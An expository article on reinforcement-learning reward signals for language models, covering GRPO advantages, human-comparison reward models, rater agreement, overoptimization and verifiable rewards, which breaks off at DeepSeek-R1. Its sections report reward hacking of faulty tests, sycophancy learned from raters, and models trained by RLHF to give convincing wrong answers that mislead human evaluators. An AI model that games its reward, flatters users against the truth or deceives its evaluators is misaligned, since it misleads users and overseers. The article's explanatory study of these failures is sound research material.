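# Feedback signals for training language models with reinforcement learning: where they come from and how good they are

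## How a feedback signal trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, something grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it after a much longer stage called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge and fluent prose, but a pretrained model produces the likely continuation of a text, which for a question is often not the best answer.

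Reinforcement learning narrows that gap, but the scores limit how far, because they are the algorithm's only information about quality. If the scores favour long answers, the model will learn to write long answers. What this kind of training can achieve therefore depends largely on where the scores come from and how reliable they are.

### The training loop

A programming task might ask a language model to write a function that removes duplicate addresses from a mailing list. The model being trained, called the policy, reads the task and writes a solution. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The policy picks each token at random, with some tokens more probable than others, so eight rollouts usually produce eight somewhat different programs. A grader runs each program against a few tests and returns a number called the reward, which in this example is 1 if the program passes every test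 and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens in higher-reward rollouts more probable and those in lower-reward rollouts less probable. The process then repeats with other tasks.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the update to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

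Here θ stands for the weights, and πθ(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to token a after the text s. The gradient, ∇θ, is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more probable. Ψ is a single number for how good the result was, and the feedback signal affects training only through this number. The weights move in the direction of the gradient if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and they move further when Ψ is larger in magnitude.

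The rollouts come from the current version of the policy, or from one a few updates old, and researchers call them on-policy data. Nobody can grade them in advance, because the policy writes them during training. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 512 problems per round with 16 attempts at each, so the grader must score at least 8,192 new rollouts every round. Most recipes also limit how far one round can move the policy. With the usual limit of 20 percent, if a token starts the round with probability 0.01, the training objective gives no further credit for raising it above 0.012 until the next round.

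### From reward to advantage

The raw reward makes a poor Ψ. Suppose a grader marks out of ten and every attempt gets a seven or an eight. All the numbers are positive, so the update pushes every attempt up, the weaker ones almost as hard as the stronger. A better choice is the advantage, the amount by which an attempt beat expectations. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second large model to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and uses the average of several attempts at the same task. The advantage of an attempt with reward r is

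A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the rewards in the group.

Say two of the eight mailing-list programs pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. A passing program gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73. A failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, with two strong pushes up balancing six weaker pushes down. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) does. Dividing by the group size minus one gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) names this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

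Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If only one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. If seven pass, each gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division because dividing inflates the weight of tasks on which nearly all attempts get the same result. Lambert notes a drawback of omitting it, which is that tasks the model solves only once in many tries lose weight, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

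### Why difficulty is part of signal quality

If all eight programs pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight fail. In both cases, the weights do not change and the computing time used for the attempts is wasted, even though the grader made no mistake.

How often this happens depends on the pass rate p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At a pass rate of 25 percent, about one group of eight in ten comes out uniform. At 1 percent, about 92 percent of groups do. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts before a group holds at least one pass and one failure:

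1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

That comes to three attempts for a task the policy solves half the time, and about 100 for a task it solves either 1 or 99 percent of the time.

*DAPO* handles this problem by discarding uniform groups and drawing new tasks until the batch is full. Every group in the batch is then useful, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter discards mostly very hard and very easy tasks, which limits training to tasks of medium difficulty and excludes problems at the edge of the model's ability. It proposes making more attempts at the hard tasks. With either method, a fixed collection of tasks becomes less useful as the policy improves, because more of them become tasks it always solves.

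A similar result holds for graded scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is how widely rewards spread over the outputs a policy is likely to produce. They prove that when this variance is low, training is slow, even if the reward ranks every pair of outputs correctly. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A less accurate reward that spreads the outputs further apart can improve the policy faster than a perfectly accurate one, though they prove this only for a simplified policy in which every possible output has its own adjustable number. The variance also depends on the policy's outputs, so a grader that works well for one model can be nearly useless for another.

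### Proxy reward and true reward

A function can pass the tests without being correct. The true reward is what the designer wanted, here a function that removes duplicates from any mailing list. Training raises the proxy reward, which is the number the grader computes, here the result of a few tests.

Suppose the tests use one list in which the duplicate addresses are adjacent, and compare the program's output with a stored answer in the original order. A program that deletes only adjacent repeats will pass, though it would fail on most real lists. This is a false positive, a wrong response that the grader rewards. Another program removes every duplicate and returns the addresses in alphabetical order. It is correct, because the task did not mention order, but it gets zero because its output does not match the stored answer. This is a false negative, a correct response that the grader does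 not reward.

Both errors change the advantages. With one false positive in the group that has two correct programs, three of the eight programs have reward 1. The wrong program receives +1.29 instead of −0.58, and each correct program drops from +1.73 to +1.29. If the grader instead marks one of the two correct programs as wrong, that program receives −0.38, and training makes the policy less likely to produce it.

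Whether the policy can learn to cause an error matters more than how often the error occurs, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty graders. A grader that misjudges one response in twenty at random favours no particular behaviour and mostly weakens the signal. The faulty mailing-list test errs the same way every time, so a policy that happens to find the shortcut is rewarded whenever it uses it, and learns to use it more. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without doing what the designer wanted.

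The true reward depends on what the designer chooses to value. If a response reaches the correct answer through muddled reasoning, a designer who cares only about final answers will count it as a success, while one who also wants sound reasoning will call it a false positive.

### Credit assignment

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. This is tolerable for a ten-line function but becomes a problem in longer work. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a solution to an easy mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, while one to a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser, may take 10 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If the agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3, then acts correctly dozens of times but fails at the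 end, GRPO penalises the correct actions as much as the mistake. The problem of working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment.

Successful attempts have the same problem. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy complained that training reinforces the mistaken steps in a successful attempt along with the correct ones, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw".

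The method still works because it averages over many attempts. If the eight programs in the earlier example are equally long, a coding habit that appears in one passing program and three failing ones receives a total of 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero up to rounding. Programs with the habit passed at the same rate as the whole group. A habit that appears in both passing programs and one failing program receives about +2.89. Over thousands of groups, steps associated with success accumulate a positive total, while the contributions of irrelevant steps tend to cancel. But the cancelling takes many attempts, and long attempts take more computation to repeat and contain more steps whose effects must be separated.

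A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when the pass rate is one half. At a pass rate of 1 percent, it carries about 0.08 bits. In pretraining, the model sees the right answer at every token, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that it gains up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 by the end. The essay *bits per sample* imagines a model that has to learn how to continue "The sky is" by reinforcement learning alone, trying one wrong word after another from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Reinforcement learning works far better than these figures suggest it should, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why. This is probably partly because pretraining has already supplied most of the ability, so a few bits are enough to select among things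 the model can already do. That would fit Lambert's observation that reinforcement learning became practical for reasoning only with the leading models of about 2024 and later.

One remedy is to score every step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a model grades each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. This requires judging the value of a partial solution, and Karpathy's view was that nobody had found an obvious way to automate that. Another remedy is to restore the situation just before a step, continue from there both with the step and with an alternative, and compare the average results. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the step's effect, provided the restored situation is the same and everything afterwards runs under the same rules. These replays take more computing, but a written log can't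 replace them, because in some cases it isn't enough to determine even whether a step helped or hurt.

### How to compare sources of reward

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* holds that a task is easy to train on when people agree about what a good solution is and when checks are fast, run in parallel, contain little noise and allow fine ranking. Comparing sources of reward across many kinds of task calls for a slightly different list:

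- Agreement with true quality: how closely the proxy reward follows what the designer wanted, on the responses that the policy actually produces.
- Random error, which favours no particular behaviour and which more data can partly average out.
- Exploitable error, which the policy can learn to trigger. More data does not help here, and more training makes it worse.
- Range of tasks. Unit tests give a clear yes or no for code, while writing is much harder to judge, as Karpathy remarked in a comment that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.
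- Detail: whether the signal is one number for a long attempt, or separate information about its parts.
- Delay. A test suite may finish in seconds. Checking whether a new diet improves people's health takes years.
- Cost per score, which multiplies quickly when each round needs thousands of them.

These properties conflict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes human labels as expensive, labels from AI models as biased, and automatic checks as sparse and confined to certain kinds of task. Training on human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually uses a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which response people would prefer. Training on automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the checking program is called the verifier. These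 two sources and three newer ones are described below, roughly in the order they became important.

| Source | How the reward arises | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | People pick the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices | Covers almost any task | Labels are slow and expensive; the policy can exploit the reward model |
| Checkable answers | A verifier compares the answer with a key or runs tests | Fast and cheap per score | Suits few kinds of task; often a single pass or fail |
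| Model judges with rubrics | A language model grades the response against written criteria | Reaches open-ended work, with some detail | The judge has biases that the policy can exploit |
| User behaviour | Developers infer quality from actions such as keeping or deleting a suggested edit | Real tasks in large numbers | Noisy; people may keep what pleases them over what is correct |
| Measured outcomes | An instrument or a log records a result, such as a running time or a laboratory reading | Rests on events, not on a grader's opinion | Often slow or costly; hard to trace to one step |

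## Human comparisons and learned reward models, 2017 to 2025

People want many things from a language model that nobody knows how to check with a program, such as tactful advice or a summary that captures the point of a long post. But people can read two summaries and pick the better one. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers turned such choices into the standard feedback signal for chatbots.

### From video clips to chatbots

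The method took its modern form on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program attempting a task and asked which was better. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, which was far too slow for judging everything a program did over thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network to predict the contractors' choices and used its predictions as the reward, so people judged less than 1 percent of what the program did.

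The method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 comparisons per task. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program improved considerably on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

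Two of their choices lasted. They asked people for comparisons because these were more consistent than absolute scores. They also kept collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, the policy drifted into behaviour that the reward predictor had little training data on. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without winning any, which produced endless identical rallies.

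In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language. Their labelers made 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on these comparisons, wrote summaries that labelers preferred to the original posters' own 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points. The labeling took thousands of hours.

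Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) went beyond summarisation in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained on prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into its test interface, along with prompts written by labelers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's outputs for 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, so a single ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, started from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model with up to 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3. When both models were full-sized, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. The example answers account for some of this improvement, but training on comparisons added more.

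In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. They gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and another 44,000 for harmlessness, in which the workers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two. The goals conflicted, and a reward model trained mainly for one did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained on both sets learned both goals, and the policy trained with it was very helpful and much less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone. For about five weeks, the team also retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly on fresh comparisons, which further improved the policy in the crowdworkers' judgement.

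### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters choose between pairs, but the training algorithm needs a number for a single response. The link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a positive strength s, and suppose that its chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

P(A preferred to B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Now write each strength as s = exp(r) and call r the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

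P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function converts the gap between the rewards of responses A and B into a predicted probability that a rater prefers A. Equal rewards give 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives odds of e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 73.1 percent. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Conversely, if 73 percent of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.995. Chess ratings use the same arithmetic on a different scale, and Bai and colleagues convert a gap of 1 into about 174 Elo points.

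The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a choice of token. When a rater has preferred response w to response l, training lowers the loss

−log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

If the reward model already scores the chosen response 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores it 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. The size of the gradient that widens the gap between the scores is one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Choices to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it the most, including those that raters made carelessly.

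The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the original human summaries averaged zero. The formula also implies that raters almost never err when one response is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better response at 95 percent, however large the gap.

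The formula fits ordinary responses well. Bai and colleagues sorted pairs by the gap in predicted reward and checked how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring response. The results lay very close to the sigmoid curve for reward models trained on helpfulness alone, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

### How often raters agree

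A reward model can only learn what the comparisons contain, and raters often contradict each other. Tossing a coin would give 50 percent agreement.

| Study | Who made the choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers, on the training data | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A labeler and a researcher | 77% (± 2) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% (± 4) |
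| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers who produced training data | 72.6% (± 1.5) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers who produced none | 77.3% (± 1.3) |
| Bai and colleagues | A crowdworker and a researcher | about 63% |

In the summarisation study, agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient labelers on the easiest.

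How accurately a reward model can predict one rater's choices depends on how often raters agree and how their disagreement is spread across pairs. If all pairs are alike and each rater picks the better response with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73 percent then means that 84 percent of raters pick the better response, which is a reward gap of about 1.65, and a perfect predictor would be right 84 percent of the time. Raters would also agree 73 percent of the time if they were unanimous on 46 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, but a perfect predictor would then be right only 73 percent of the time. Real data lie somewhere between these cases, so a reward model with an accuracy in the seventies may already be close to the ceiling.

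Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy. When the researchers held one group of labelers out of training, accuracy on that group was 69.6 percent. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences these labelers shared, though all of them had been through the same hiring process. In the summarisation study, doubling the number of comparisons added only about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8.

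### Taste and error

Two careful readers can disagree about a summary because one values brevity and the other completeness, or because one of them missed that it swaps the borrower and the lender. Instructions, practice and extra labels reduce oversights but don't remove differences in preference.

The best evidence on why labellers disagree comes from the summarisation study. Its researchers had written the labelling instructions themselves, yet they agreed on only about 65 percent of the hardest pairs and 80 percent of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion probably wouldn't have removed settled differences of taste, so much of the disagreement looks like the result of oversight or vague criteria. However, people who talk also adopt conventions and defer to each other, which could explain some of the increase.

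Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If each label had independently had a 72 percent chance of matching the researchers' choice, the majority would have matched 81 percent of the time. The shortfall could mean that some pairs were too close for extra votes to help much, or that the labelers shared a view that the researchers didn't. The team still usually paid for one label per pair, so that it could cover more pairs. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep, and dropping the workers who agreed least with others brought no improvement.

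The team's methods partly explain the low figure of 63 percent at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and vetted them on the quality of their writing, not their choices. But some of the choices were wrong. Workers had been told that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred replies containing dead web links, which they could have detected with one click.

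The Bradley–Terry model treats taste and error in the same way, as noise around a single scale. If 60 percent of raters prefer a formal tone and 40 percent a casual one, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4 in favour of formality, and a policy that maximises reward will learn to be formal with everybody. If 60 percent of raters instead believe the same false claim, the comparisons look identical, and the policy will learn to make the claim. Distinguishing the two cases requires somebody who knows the right answer.

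### Overoptimization

Raters see only a sample of what a model can write. Training then pushes the policy toward responses unlike any in that sample, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Stiennon and colleagues observed an early case of the resulting problem, which researchers call overoptimization. As they optimised harder against one of their reward models, labelers at first liked the summaries more and then less, until summaries with higher predicted scores tended to be worse.

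The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The policy then maximises

r(x, y) − λ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and the starting policy give to that response, and λ sets the price. The average of the logarithm over the current policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A KL divergence of 9 means that the trained policy makes its own responses, in the geometric mean, e⁹ or about 8,100 times as likely as the starting policy did.

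Measuring overoptimization properly would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They defined its scores as the ground truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

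They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy reward model picks one, with no change to the policy's weights. Best-of-n has an exact formula for the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
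- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

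The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the gold score is highest at

d = α / (2β)

where it equals α²/(4β). It is back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

with a height of β exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain disappears at e times the peak distance. (The logarithmic form fails very close to d = 0, where it would give an infinite slope.) As an illustration, take α/β = 4 in the best-of-n case. The peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and about 150 samples, while losing the whole gain would take some 24 million samples. Best-of-n does its damage slowly, because drawing more samples from an unchanged policy moves d very little. Reinforcement learning has no such brake, since each update starts from the policy that the last one left behind.

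The proxy score kept rising long after the gold score began to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and a higher peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

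Fresh comparisons help more. If developers divide the policy's movement away from its starting point into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula gains the term βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The highest reachable gold score is then k times what it was. That can't hold for large k, but it may help explain why weekly retraining helped at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues also found overoptimization with real human data. They trained separate reward models on two halves of their comparisons, optimized a policy against one, and scored it with the other. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the independent one did.

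Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but they can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these algorithms when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not mean much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, which is what developers pay for, but did not identify an explicit law for it. It also lists two partial remedies from other work, which are lowering scores to make them pessimistic and combining several reward models.

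### Sycophancy learned from raters

Human raters make mistakes, unlike the gold model, which was right by definition. A policy can get higher reward by exploiting these mistakes, even if the reward model reproduces the raters' judgments perfectly. For example, raters may favor responses that agree with them, which can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

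*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

To look for the cause of sycophancy, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) used GPT-4 to compare the replies in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model given only these features predicted the crowdworker's choice 71.3 percent of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage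 points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 gave a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher still, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply above the explained correction 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each false reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures show how raters respond to unusually persuasive falsehoods rather than to typical model output.

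During Claude 2's reinforcement learning against such a reward model, some forms of sycophancy grew, including praise for work that the user claimed to like. Best-of-n sampling against the same reward model reduced other forms. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters can't be the only source of the sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, further weaken the case that raters reward sycophancy. They count agreement as sycophancy only if the user's claim was invalid, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models'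 answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries built to capture differences in values. Much of the preference for agreeable replies appeared where the user was right.

However, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the bias depends more on who the raters are and what they are asked than on a general human tendency. Arena voters may be picking the reply they personally like, often in an argument of their own, while Community Alignment raters are taking part in a study about values. Even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a reward model that agreement is good in itself.

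Raters may not notice that they enjoy being agreed with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Ratings from ordinary users can also reward sycophancy, as OpenAI found with the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025.

### Wrong answers that look right

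A rater who can't tell whether an answer is correct will judge whether it seems correct, and training can widen the gap between seeming correct and being correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with about 150 hours of human evaluation. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs to solve programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

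The researchers trained one question-answering model with a reward model built from careful human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

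After training, evaluators approved more of the outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the outputs were hardly more often correct. The false positive rate, here the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose in every case:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
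| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After models were trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged their outputs 58.5 percent of the time, worse than guessing. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them.

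The time limits surely made matters worse, since nobody can read a passage of 5,000 tokens properly in three minutes. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. But the evaluators tried as hard as before, and training on true correctness instead made the models more accurate and far less misleading. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. A developer who checks progress by reading a few samples may be fooled as the evaluators were.

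### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers mostly compare reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues found that low reward variance makes training slow regardless of accuracy. Comparing models by accuracy therefore misses an important property, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and not on how far apart they are.

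Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four drafts, with true qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which ranks all six pairs correctly but gives a reward variance of only 0.000125. A second model scores them 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, which ranks one pair incorrectly but gives a variance of about 0.082, roughly 650 times larger. The theoretical minimum training time scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it is almost nine times higher with the first model, even though that model ranks the drafts perfectly.

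Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem. Razin and colleagues put the reward models in their experiments on a common scale first, and the effect remained. A reward model needs to separate the outputs that the policy actually writes. If it gives very different scores to fluent text and gibberish, but nearly the same score to two decent drafts, most of its range is useless to a policy that never writes gibberish. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy with higher variance sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did. Accuracy still matters over a long run, because errors steer the policy in the wrong direction, and high variance makes it move that way faster.

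Benchmarks for reward models have a related weakness. They typically use a fixed set of ranked responses from other models, while in training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses. Several earlier studies had found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy did not reliably produce better language models. When each ranking comes from a single human choice, rater disagreement also limits the score that even a perfect reward model could get. A more useful test would draw responses from the policy, have trusted raters rank them, and report both how often the reward model orders them correctly and how widely its rewards vary.

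### What human comparisons are still used for

Human comparisons are now used less where something cheaper works. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept them for helpfulness but used an AI model to judge harm, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 2. Human comparisons remain hard to replace where people recognise quality but can't write down a rule for it, as with tone, tact or the usefulness of advice. They are also the direct way to find out what different groups want, which is the purpose of a dataset like Community Alignment.

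People also check the automatic graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade more than 40,000 examples for sycophancy, which would have been slow and expensive by hand. Before relying on it, three of them labelled 299 responses, discussed their disagreements, and found that the model matched their majority verdict 92 percent of the time. A few hundred careful human judgements can support many more automatic ones, if the people making them have the time and knowledge to be right.

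## Checkable answers in mathematics and code, 2021 to 2026

Some tasks need no rater because a program can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with a key, or run code to see whether it works. The reward then doesn't depend on a model's guess about what people would prefer, which removes the kind of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. An answer key applies the same rule to every rollout and doesn't have to extrapolate, so developers can train against it for much longer, although keys and tests contain mistakes of their own.

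### From measuring code to training on it

In 2021, OpenAI introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests, to measure its code-writing model Codex. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems on a single try and 70.2 percent with 100 tries per problem. The model could often write a correct program, but not reliably, and running the tests was enough to find the correct ones.

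A year later, researchers at Salesforce introduced CodeRL, which used test results as a reward. A program got −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1 if it passed every test. The intermediate values gave the policy something to learn from on problems it couldn't yet solve. Lambert lists other forerunners from 2022 and 2023, such as STaR (the "self-taught reasoner"), which trained models on their own reasoning when it had led to a correct answer. Compared with later methods, these either ran at a smaller scale or gave up general ability for better mathematics and code.

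OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first widely known large-scale success. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a single try, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI said it used large-scale reinforcement learning but published little about the rewards.

The name RLVR came two months later with Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They changed it because a task can be checkable without having a single true answer. For example, many different programs sort a list correctly, and one set of tests can accept them all.

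### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published a full recipe in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first showing it worked solutions. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

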